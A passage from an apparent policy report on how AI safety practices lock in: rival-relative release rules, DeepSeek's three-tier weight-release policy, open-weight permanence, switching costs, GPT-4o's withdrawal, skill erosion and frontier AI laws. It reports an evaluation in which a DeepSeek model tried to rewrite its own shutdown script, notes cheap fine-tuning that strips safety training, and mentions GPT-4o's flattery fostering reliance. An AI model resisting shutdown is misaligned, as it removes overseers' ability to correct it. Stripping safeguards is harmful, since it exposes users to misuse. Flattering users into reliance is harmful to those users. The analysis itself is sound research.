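These provisions spread quickly. Anthropic's original 2023 framework let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their provisions in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. The companies may have copied one another or all responded to the same competition. Williams and colleagues report no case of a company invoking such a provision, so it is still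 unknown how strongly developers would respond to a rival's release.

OpenAI used comparisons with other models when it decided to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers first tried to produce the most dangerous version an attacker could make, by further training the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. OpenAI reported that even this version performed worse than o3, which it already offered through its own servers and had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. A competitor's release makes this second comparison easier to pass, although it doesn't change the High threshold. If a rival had published a stronger open-weight model a month earlier, even the slight increase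 in biology might have disappeared.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers its models through its website and API and also publishes their weights, mostly under a licence with very few conditions. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks, which set out for the first time when it would not publish weights. The document's status is uncertain because the Chinese news outlet Guancha (观察者网) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that it had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day.

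The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. In each area, DeepSeek asks what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It approves hosted access and open weights separately, so a model may qualify for one but not the other.

When DeepSeek tests a model it might publish, it turns off the filters that protect its hosted service, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an outside evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

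DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers. It does this separately for each risk area, not by overall ability (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). The fullest account of the conditions is 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, on the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi.

- **L1:** The model is weaker in that area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after its ordinary assessment.
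- **L2:** The model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is below the frontier. DeepSeek must check it against a set of red lines, apply safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), consider releasing it in stages, and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3:** The model matches or exceeds the frontier, which DeepSeek judges by leading hosted models. It may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin and the company records it internally.

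L3 models also need the committee's approval, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) from the news site Ifeng (凤凰网科技).

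Both comparisons are with whatever models exist at the time, so the same model can fall in different tiers on different dates. Suppose DeepSeek has an unreleased model that scores 70 on a test of hacking ability, and other developers' models improve over a year.

| Date | Strongest open-weight model | Strongest hosted model | Tier of the model that scores 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 55 | 68 | L3 |
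| June | 62 | 80 | L2 |
| December | 74 | 88 | L1 |

In January, DeepSeek would need to show a safety margin before publishing this model. By December, it could publish the model after a routine assessment, although the model would be just as good at hacking.

The red lines limit this effect. DeepSeek takes them from a framework by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework defines them by the setting in which people use a model, the source of the threat and the abilities that make the harm possible, so they don't appear to change when a competitor releases a model. But DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only for models in L2 and L3. If the strongest open-weight model had already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would be in L1 and would not need the analysis. DeepSeek might still withhold that model after the ordinary assessment,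 since it says it will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

An L1 release also can't raise the limit for the next model, because by definition a stronger open-weight model is already available. L2 and L3 releases can raise it if DeepSeek counts its own models among the open-weight references. For example, publishing a model that scores 70 when the previous best was 62 would put its later models scoring below 70 in L1. DeepSeek records each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, which might reveal this kind of gradual increase. It is harder to know whether the company would then refuse a release, because it does not publish the record of its safety margins.

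### The case for matching a rival

The argument for relative rules is that one careful developer may achieve very little. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, and a rival's equally capable model will help them. If 95 of them would switch to the rival, the careful developer's safeguards stop only 5. The safeguards may also block legitimate requests and drive customers away. The developer might do more good by spending the money for these safeguards on other safety work.

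This argument depends on how easily people can switch models. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same when a developer lowers its safeguards to a rival's level. Would-be misusers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it with little trouble, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. If only 60 of the hundred people know about the rival's model and can run it, the careful developer's safeguards stop 40 people instead of 5. Open-weight models can be especially hard for beginners, who may need their own hardware and some technical skill to run them.

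The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second model that does the same will harm its own users too. Two developers with 50 million users each would cause about twice as much harm as one. The same applies to loss of control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control. A second model with the same independent chance raises the total to 1.99%, and it could be higher if the two models interacted.

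A developer also has to assess its rivals' models correctly, which is even harder than assessing its own because a company may exaggerate what its model can do and say little about its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, but that required the two companies to cooperate.

Open-weight models are easier to check because anyone can download and test them, so they are the rival models most likely to satisfy a requirement like OpenAI's for rigorous confirmation. But nobody can withdraw them if the judgement turns out to be wrong.

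Legal and reputational risks weaken the feedback by giving developers some reason to keep their safeguards even when their own rules would let them relax. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that recognised a danger and then relaxed its protections could struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Blaming a rival may not help either, because some courts hold several companies liable for an injury even when no single company could have prevented it. The public might also lose trust in a company that openly lowers its standards.

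### Two stable states or a ratchet

Safety rules that depend on what competitors release can create two stable states even when every developer follows them exactly. Suppose two companies each have a hosted model that, without strong safeguards, would raise the risk of misuse from 100 to 130. The models are interchangeable, so the risk is also 130 if both are offered. Each company's rules let it add no more than 10% to the risk already present.

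If neither company offers its model without the safeguards, the first to do so would add 30%, which the rules forbid. But if both already do, each can correctly say that its model adds nothing, because misusers could turn to the other. Both situations comply with the rules, and which one the companies are in depends on what happened earlier. One company could start the permissive state by mistake, and correcting the mistake would not end it if the other had already followed. To get back to 100, both would have to restore their safeguards together.

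A fixed baseline removes the permissive state, because 130 is above the limit of 110 whatever the other company does. A floor like OpenAI's also removes it if both companies have one. Two companies can't each be more protective than the other, so neither could justify staying at a low level, and both would have to restore their safeguards to full strength.

The floor fails if the companies underestimate each other's safeguards. Suppose both start with safeguards rated 80 out of 100, and each underestimates the other's by 10 points and aims to be 5 points stricter. The first company thinks its rival is at 70 and moves to 75. The rival then thinks the first is at 65 and moves to 70, so the first moves to 65. Each believes throughout that it is the more careful one. Sharing evidence about safeguards, as OpenAI promised to do, would help prevent this.

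A rival with no minimum safety standard of its own can also keep standards down. OpenAI could stay only slightly stricter than the rival while the rival's model was available, then restore its full safeguards when the rival withdrew or improved the model. OpenAI's weaker safeguards would persist because the rival's model remained available, and ending them would not require a joint agreement.

Open weights change the outcome because their developer cannot recall them. If one of the two companies publishes its model's weights, the baseline risk stays at 130 even if both later want to return to 100. An agreement between them could still prevent further increases, but it couldn't undo this one.

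DeepSeek's tiers combine both kinds of baseline. In the example above, if the leading companies withdrew their best hosted models in June and the frontier fell from 80 back to 68, the model that scores 70 would return from L2 to L3. Restraint by hosted developers would make DeepSeek's rules stricter. The open-weight baseline cannot fall in this way. By December, the public model that scores 74 keeps DeepSeek's model in L1 permanently.

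The danger from public models can decline even though their capabilities never do. A model that finds flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers once people have fixed those flaws, and better vaccines would reduce the harm from some biological weapons. A developer that measures risk could therefore tighten its rules again after a few years of better defences. DeepSeek's tiers compare capabilities, so they would not reflect the improvement, although its red-line analysis might.

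Restraint can also reinforce itself. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish open weights, recently announced steps to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models. If every such developer did the same, the open-weight baseline would not rise, and DeepSeek's new models would fall into L2 or L3 as they improved. But this would last only until someone published a stronger model. If each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 23%. With twenty developers, it is 64%. A large group can protect a restrictive practice from chance deviations when others can reverse them, but when a single release is permanent, each additional developer makes the practice harder to maintain.

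## Why deployed models are hard to withdraw

A developer can't recall published weights. It can switch off a hosted model at any time, but customers who have built their work around the model may object or leave. Both obstacles can keep a particular model in use longer than its developer wants. They don't necessarily keep a release or safety practice in place, and a practice can be easier to change when customers find it hard to leave.

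### What happens to weights after publication

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only through its own servers. It then published the weights under a licence that, TechInformed reports, lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, with some conditions for large commercial services. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, would fit on a hard drive at one byte each.

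Someone who downloads the weights can run them on rented computers without Moonshot's knowledge. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or build it into a program that acts without supervision. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who did this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models with less than $200 of computing. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens the safeguards by accident.

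The user can then upload the modified model for others to download and modify again. Moonshot tested only the version it published, so the third or fourth version may reach the public untested.

If Moonshot later discovers that Kimi K3 is more dangerous than it thought, it can delete its own copy, ask websites to remove theirs and publish a safer version. But a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The licence may not help much either. Meta's licence prohibited military uses of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

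A recall might still reach most users, but it would probably stop a lot of harmless use and very little of the use that worried the developer. Few people own the hardware to run a model this large, so many would use it through hosting companies, which could agree to drop it. Models with more than 100 billion parameters also account for only about 1% of all downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). But Tse and colleagues think that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced groups, and these groups could keep running their own copies after a recall.

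The same permanence attracts users. In its July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts among the benefits of open models that they give people a dependable base no provider can change or withdraw.

### The next model is a separate decision

A developer that has published one model's weights can withhold the next model's, but people can keep using the weights already published. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Llama still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives (modified versions that people upload to Hugging Face), even though Meta released few new Llama models in the year before April 2026. Similarly, DeepSeek's release tiers can restrict only its future models.

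A norm of open release might still sustain itself through a network effect, as QWERTY did. When many people use a family of models, they write tools and guides for it, share modified versions, and learn its quirks. Employers can then hire people who already know it, which gives newcomers a reason to choose the same family.

Alibaba's Qwen models are the clearest current example of a release that would be hard to withdraw. They have more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), while Alibaba's own team counts over 300,000. Hugging Face judged that Qwen "has become embedded in the default workflow of developers" (quoted in Zhang, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, 2026).

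But Llama lost its earlier lead over Qwen. The two families were level in September 2025, with about 325 million downloads each. By March 2026 Qwen had 942 million and Llama 476 million. One likely reason is that many of the tools work with any open family, so people who move from Llama to Qwen can keep most of what they have learned. Much of that knowledge is useless with a hosted model, whose weights outsiders cannot modify. The network effect may therefore tie people more firmly to open-weight models than to any one family.

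New open models near the frontier come from only a few companies, most of them Chinese. According to Aspen Digital, Chinese developers had made six of the seven best open models on three sets of rankings in early July 2026. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among research papers that relied on a single family of models, Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices. Even in the United States, most open models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, 华尔街见闻 reports.

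If Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI (Zhipu AI) stopped publishing weights, users would keep the models they had but get few new ones near the frontier. Users who had built tools and skills around these models would have reason to complain, but no way to replace the missing models. A practice that benefits millions of people can therefore be easy to change if a handful of companies decide whether to continue it.

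### How much time a withdrawal buys

Open models also limit the benefit of withdrawing a dangerous hosted model, because an open model of similar ability may appear within months. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The leading open model in these tests was Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it had fewer simulations than short tasks.

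If open models trail by 4 to 7 months and a developer withdraws a model three months after releasing it, an open model will catch up one to four months later. Defenders can use this time to fix vulnerable software. After that, attackers can get the same ability from the open model with fewer obstacles than before, since safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of the recent open models.

The gap between open and closed models could widen again. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, further than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11, but well short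 of the best American models, which reached 28.5.

### What ties customers to a hosted model

Suppose a developer withdraws a hosted model that an insurance company uses to sort claims. The insurer has to adapt its software, rewrite its prompts (the instructions it gives the model), and then check that the replacement doesn't make new kinds of mistakes. These are switching costs, which are what a customer must spend or lose to change from one option to another.

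Some retesting is necessary even when the model stays the same. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied companies that host open-weight models and found that price, speed, reliability and limits on request length can differ between companies hosting the same weights. They also found that customers kept using older versions of models after newer ones came out.

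Contracts and transition periods also delay withdrawal. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers organisations a limited period on older models while they adapt their work to a new one. A developer that has agreed to provide a model for a year may have to wait up to a year before withdrawing it, but can then do so freely.

Stored data can make switching providers look very expensive. When a customer has a long conversation with a model, the provider can keep a processed copy of it, called a cache, and charge much less for each further message. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) measured the cost of moving such a conversation from a DeepSeek service to a Qwen one. Sending a history of 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to the new provider cost about 26 times as much as sending it again to the old one.

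The customer pays this only once, though, and the new provider charged 44% less than the old one to process the same history without a cache. Once the old provider has deleted its cached copy, moving the conversation therefore costs less than continuing it there.

Many people use several AI assistants and so avoid depending on one supplier. In a survey of 170 active users of AI assistants, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82% used at least two and 53% used at least three. Of the 45 Claude users, 14 had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 12 of the 139 ChatGPT users. The sample was small and the respondents were unusually interested in technology, so these figures probably overstate how readily most people switch.

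Businesses are also dividing their work among several models. 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* describes research by the bank UBS on "model routing", in which a company sends simple tasks to cheap models and only the hardest ones to the most expensive. Such a company already has software that works with several models, so it can move tasks between them easily. An insurer whose regulator has approved one model would find this much harder, but there are no good measurements of how common such cases are.

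### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and replaced it with GPT-5. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these customers had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

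This warmth was also a safety concern. OpenAI had cancelled an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements in GPT-5. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts by protesting users and found that 27% expressed personal attachment to the model. Other users complained about losing prompts and business processes that they had spent a long time adapting to it.

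*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model that responds well to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The users a model harms by encouraging dependence might then fight hardest to keep it.

But the protest only delayed GPT-4o's removal. OpenAI gave later models more personality and let users choose how warm or enthusiastic they were. In September 2025 it also began passing some sensitive conversations to other models, even when the user had selected GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026 it announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and two weeks later it removed the model from ChatGPT again.

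For every 100 million daily users, 0.1% is still 100,000 people. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people made their own substitutes. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, and in March it retired GPT-5.1 as well.

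The protest therefore delayed the withdrawal by 190 days, which looks much more like slow adjustment than lock-in. During the delay GPT-4o was no longer the default, so anyone who didn't choose it moved to a newer model. A developer can withdraw a model this way on purpose, by changing the default first and removing the old model when few people still use it.

Companies that had built GPT-4o into their own software kept it for longer. OpenAI removed one version from its API in February 2026, but its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* still listed GPT-4o as available through the API in mid-2026.

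### Winning customers and keeping them

Switching costs can encourage a developer to hurry when it is looking for customers, and can help it keep those customers if it later becomes stricter. In a 2007 survey of research on switching costs and network effects, the economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer explained that customers who can't easily leave are profitable later, so companies compete hard to sign them up first, often with low introductory prices.

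Suppose it costs any supplier 10 a year to serve a customer, and the customer would have to spend 6 to switch. In the second year, the customer's current supplier can charge almost 16, because leaving for a rival that charges 10 would cost the customer 16. Suppliers know in advance that they can make this profit of 6, so in the first year they are willing to charge as little as 4.

An AI developer could also compete for these customers by releasing a model sooner. If a rival signs them while the developer runs a three-month safety test, the developer loses the later profits as well as three months of revenue. Switching costs therefore increase the reward for being the only permissive developer. As the two-developer example showed, a large enough reward makes shared restraint unstable.

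Now suppose the developer already has its customers and introduces a safety filter that makes the service worth 4 less to each of them. If it charges 10, like its rivals, its customers will stay, because leaving would cost them 6. If it already charges almost 16, they will leave unless it lowers its price. Switching costs therefore let an established developer become stricter without losing customers, but only if it hasn't already used them to raise prices.

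New customers have no switching costs and will choose a rival without the filter. This hardly matters in a mature market, but if the number of customers doubles in a year, half of the next year's customers will be new, and the strict developer could lose all of them to rivals.

The evidence suggests that established developers have to compete for customers and are not well protected by their position. Many people use several assistants, companies divide their work among models, and Llama lost its lead among open models within months. In August 2025, OpenAI agreed to restore GPT-4o within a day of withdrawing it, although that model's users were unusually attached to it. A developer that becomes stricter can't rely on its customers being unable to leave.

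If switching is this easy, though, Farrell and Klemperer's argument doesn't fully explain why developers hurry, because a customer who can leave next year is worth less today. Developers may hurry simply because customers move quickly to whichever model is best, so every month's lead is valuable. The pressure would then last as long as customers behaved this way, even without any lock-in from the early years.

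### Losing the skills to do without AI

A programmer who has forgotten how to find errors unaided can switch from ChatGPT to Claude but can't easily manage without either. Lost skills therefore make people dependent on AI in general rather than on a particular supplier. This dependence would matter most if developers or governments wanted to withdraw a whole class of models.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who work either alone or with AI and tend to copy whoever earns more. Someone working alone earns an amount equal to their skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. Someone using AI earns a fixed amount b, whatever their skill. Practice slowly raises skill towards 1, and relying on AI lets it fall towards 0.

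A population of experts adopts AI only if b is above 1, because otherwise they earn more alone. When everyone relies on AI, a person who stops using it has almost no skill, so at first they earn almost nothing. They improve with practice, but often return to AI before they earn enough for anyone to copy them. With Lambiotte's standard settings, the population gives up AI only if b falls below 0.32. When b is between 0.32 and 1, people may all use AI or all work alone, depending on what they did before. If skills didn't fade, both thresholds would be 1.

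How quickly people relearn determines the lower threshold. If they relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49, which makes returning easier. Faster forgetting does not change this threshold, but it means that fewer AI users can tip the population into dependence.

A temporary advantage can also have a permanent effect. In one version of the model, people occasionally change their way of working at random, and most work alone when b is 0.6. If b rises to 1.2 for about 16 rounds of decisions, perhaps because AI companies offer low prices, and then returns to 0.6, most people may go on using AI. Sixteen rounds is roughly four months if people reconsider once a week.

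A return to working without AI also depends on who still has the skills. In one of Lambiotte's examples, skill among people who work without AI contributes about three times as much to that return as the same amount of skill among AI users, who are still losing theirs. A hospital that wants to be able to stop using AI might therefore do better to keep some doctors practising without it than to give everyone occasional training.

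Competition between users could have a similar effect. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes "delegation lock-in", in which people who check AI's work can't keep up with those who accept it unchecked, and so stop checking. Hila extends Arthur's adoption model by letting the quality of results fall as AI use spreads. The paper also describes outcomes in which a minority keep checking or institutions require everyone to check.

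Managers may not notice the loss of expertise until it is too late. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) builds on a model by Caosun and Aral in which AI leaves workers worse off over their careers, for example because whoever decides how they use it has a shorter time horizon than they do. The paper extends the model to whole organisations, where a manager sees the wage savings immediately but the loss of future expertise doesn't appear in any accounts.

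These results are theoretical, and the numbers illustrate how the models work. The results can also change with the AI's design. Battu finds that the risk reverses if the AI encourages people to explore, for example by asking for their own diagnosis before it answers.

The evidence on real skills is mixed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found in a series of randomised trials that people who had used AI gave up sooner and did worse when they later worked alone. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review of studies in which AI improved people's work while they had access to it, but left them no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost access. The paper also notes that surveys linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking do not establish that skills have declined.

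Calculators are a more encouraging precedent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. It describes the effect of generative AI as an open question. For lock-in, the most important unknown is how fast people relearn lost skills, and experiments that end soon after people lose access to AI can't measure this.

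### When dependence keeps a practice in place

A supplier can change its safety practice even when customers depend on it. In the filter example, customers stayed with a developer that charged the same as its rivals, because the filter cost them 4 and leaving would have cost 6. They would have left if leaving had cost only 2.

A developer can therefore become stricter alone more easily when its customers depend on it heavily. When they depend on it less, it may have to wait for its rival to add a filter too. If both add one together, customers have nowhere better to go. But if each waits for the other, the permissive practice could persist even though customers can switch easily.

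Dependence on a supplier helps lock in a permissive practice when customers rely on a feature that a stricter practice would remove and can make the developer lose money for removing it. For example, a security company might build a product that needs a model to write working attacks, and threaten to cancel a large contract if the developer blocks them. If every leading developer has customers like this, none will want to be the first to adopt the stricter practice.

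A developer can weaken this link by finding out what its customers want and providing it in a safer form. OpenAI did something like this when it gave later models some of GPT-4o's warmth. Lost skills would be harder to address, because they would affect every supplier's customers at once. If hospitals could no longer read scans without AI and all the developers agreed to suspend their models, the hospitals would have no good alternative.

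## How law and standards fix a practice in place

Customers can leave a developer whose safety practices they dislike, but a developer that dislikes a law has to obey it, get it changed or leave the market where it applies. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, expects positive feedback to be especially common in politics, partly because exit is so difficult. If Pierson is right, a safety practice should become harder to reverse once it is law. The published safety framework is a useful test case because three governments have now written it into their rules.

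### Why political choices can be hard to undo

Once a rule exists, organisations hire people who understand it, form relationships around it, and plan on the assumption that others will follow it. These investments make the rule more attractive than an alternative in which nobody has invested. A rule may also give one group authority that the group can use to write further rules in its own favour.

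Pierson thinks mistakes last longer in politics than in business. Regulators seldom face the competition that takes customers away from badly run companies. A policy's results can take years to appear and may have many causes, so people learn slowly from its failures. The drawbacks of changing a policy usually come before the benefits, which may arrive when a different politician is in office. Legislators also deliberately make some laws hard to repeal, because their opponents may win the next election.

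As evidence of this persistence, Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on 58 voluntary associations that had each enrolled more than 1% of Americans (or half that for single-sex groups) at some time since the 1830s. Twenty-six were still above that level in the late 1990s, but the other 32 had fallen below it. The survivors may have lasted because people still wanted what they offered. Pierson gives good reasons to expect political lock-in, but persistence alone doesn't show that positive feedback caused it.

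The same obstacles also make it hard to enact a law in the first place. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill stricter than the later SB 53, but the governor's veto was enough to stop it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

### From company policy to statute

A voluntary practice is easier to turn into a rule once companies describe it in similar words. METR helped by listing the elements that companies' frameworks had in common. It then published its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template with example wording and blanks for a developer to fill in. The August version drew mainly on the EU's code of practice and also on the common elements. In November METR added California's requirements and marked which passages came from which source.

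Each new law that accepts the same wording makes the template more useful. This network effect could also make a mediocre text popular. METR itself says it does not believe the template is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

The next step was an official code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published on 10 July. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but they may choose another method. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to adopting "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". CSET suggested that the code, as a minimum standard, might indicate which norms would shape expectations worldwide.

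California then made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. The reason given in the text of SB 53, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is that the major developers had already established frameworks voluntarily "as an industry best practice", but not all of them reported enough. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same sentence.

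New York originally passed a different text. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the amendments, signed in March 2026, brought the law into line with California's.

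New York reached this agreement before California's law took effect, so it can't have been responding to evidence that the law worked. California's governor had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. California's law may therefore have made New York's more likely to resemble it. The same companies may also have put the same arguments to both states.

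### What the rules require

The three sets of rules share the idea of a framework but differ in how much they require of a developer and how severe the penalties for violations are.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who needs a framework** | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million | The same developers, if the model has a connection to New York |
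| **What it covers** | How the company assesses and reduces systemic risks, and when it considers them acceptable | The company's approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards and security | The same ten topics, "in detail" |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | Depends on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
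| **Start** | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The EU dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the EU fine comes from Article 101 of the AI Act. The fine is for breaking the Act, since the code is optional.

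For a company with revenue of $10 billion a year, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million. The company earns about $190 million in an average week, so a single $1 million fine in California would be less than an hour's revenue. If releasing a model early brings in much more than $1 million, that fine alone won't persuade the company to wait, though bad publicity or a series of violations might.

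California lawmakers cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. To meet opponents' objections, they also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California State Assembly.

### What the laws took from company practice

The ten topics in California's statute closely resemble those METR had found in companies' own policies. A large developer must describe how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and updates its framework. It must also explain how it reviews safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. But it doesn't have to state what result would make it stop. That is the most demanding commitment, and the statute requires less on it than most companies in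 METR's comparison had already promised.

In other ways California went further than a voluntary policy can. It protects employees who report dangers, requires companies to provide regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and allows the state to fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework.

This last provision makes a company's promises more credible, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to three months of testing and stops after two could be fined, while one that promises only "appropriate" testing runs much less risk. The developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in the law's text prohibits such a change.

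The EU code is more demanding. Under METR's template, a company goes ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company still writes much of the standard itself, because the code doesn't prescribe the template's risk tiers or safeguards.

The laws also differ on the baselines that companies use to judge marginal risk. The Californian and New York definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that people can already get from a public source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't argue that its model's instructions for a weapon fall outside the definition because a rival's chatbot already gives them out. This is a pre-AI baseline, but the laws use it to define which risks count, not to limit how much risk a company may create.

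The EU code requires strong protection against theft only for models at least as capable as the best open-weight model. This is reasonable because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one anyone can download. But each stronger open-weight release may exempt more models, and a model that is weaker overall could still be unusually good at something dangerous.

### People with an interest in keeping the rules

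A company that opposed a law may later defend it. Suppose a law would cost an established developer $20 million to prepare for and $2 million a year to follow, but would keep out competitors that would otherwise cost it $3 million a year. Over ten years the developer would spend $40 million and gain $30 million, so it opposes the law. Once it has spent the first $20 million, following the law for another ten years would cost $20 million, and keeping competitors out would still gain it $30 million. The developer now has a reason to oppose repeal, although the law's yearly costs and benefits have not changed.

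Employees and regulators can develop similar interests. New York's law creates an office to supervise large developers, which must pay its running costs. From 2028 the office will report every year on incidents and recommend changes to the law. Its staff will know more about frameworks than most legislators, and are unlikely to recommend abolishing them.

Law firms already sell advice on complying with AI rules, and they published guides such as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) within two days of the EU's changes to the AI Act taking effect in July 2026. But these firms earn money when rules change as well as when they stay the same, so they don't necessarily favour any particular rule. Auditors would have a clearer interest in keeping an audit requirement, but California removed its requirement before passing its law, and New York's is still only a proposal. This last step, in which an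 industry grows up around the rules and defends them, is therefore mostly a prediction for frontier AI.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU provides the best test so far of whether AI law is hard to reverse. It adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and first formally amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes. The Commission proposed this law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

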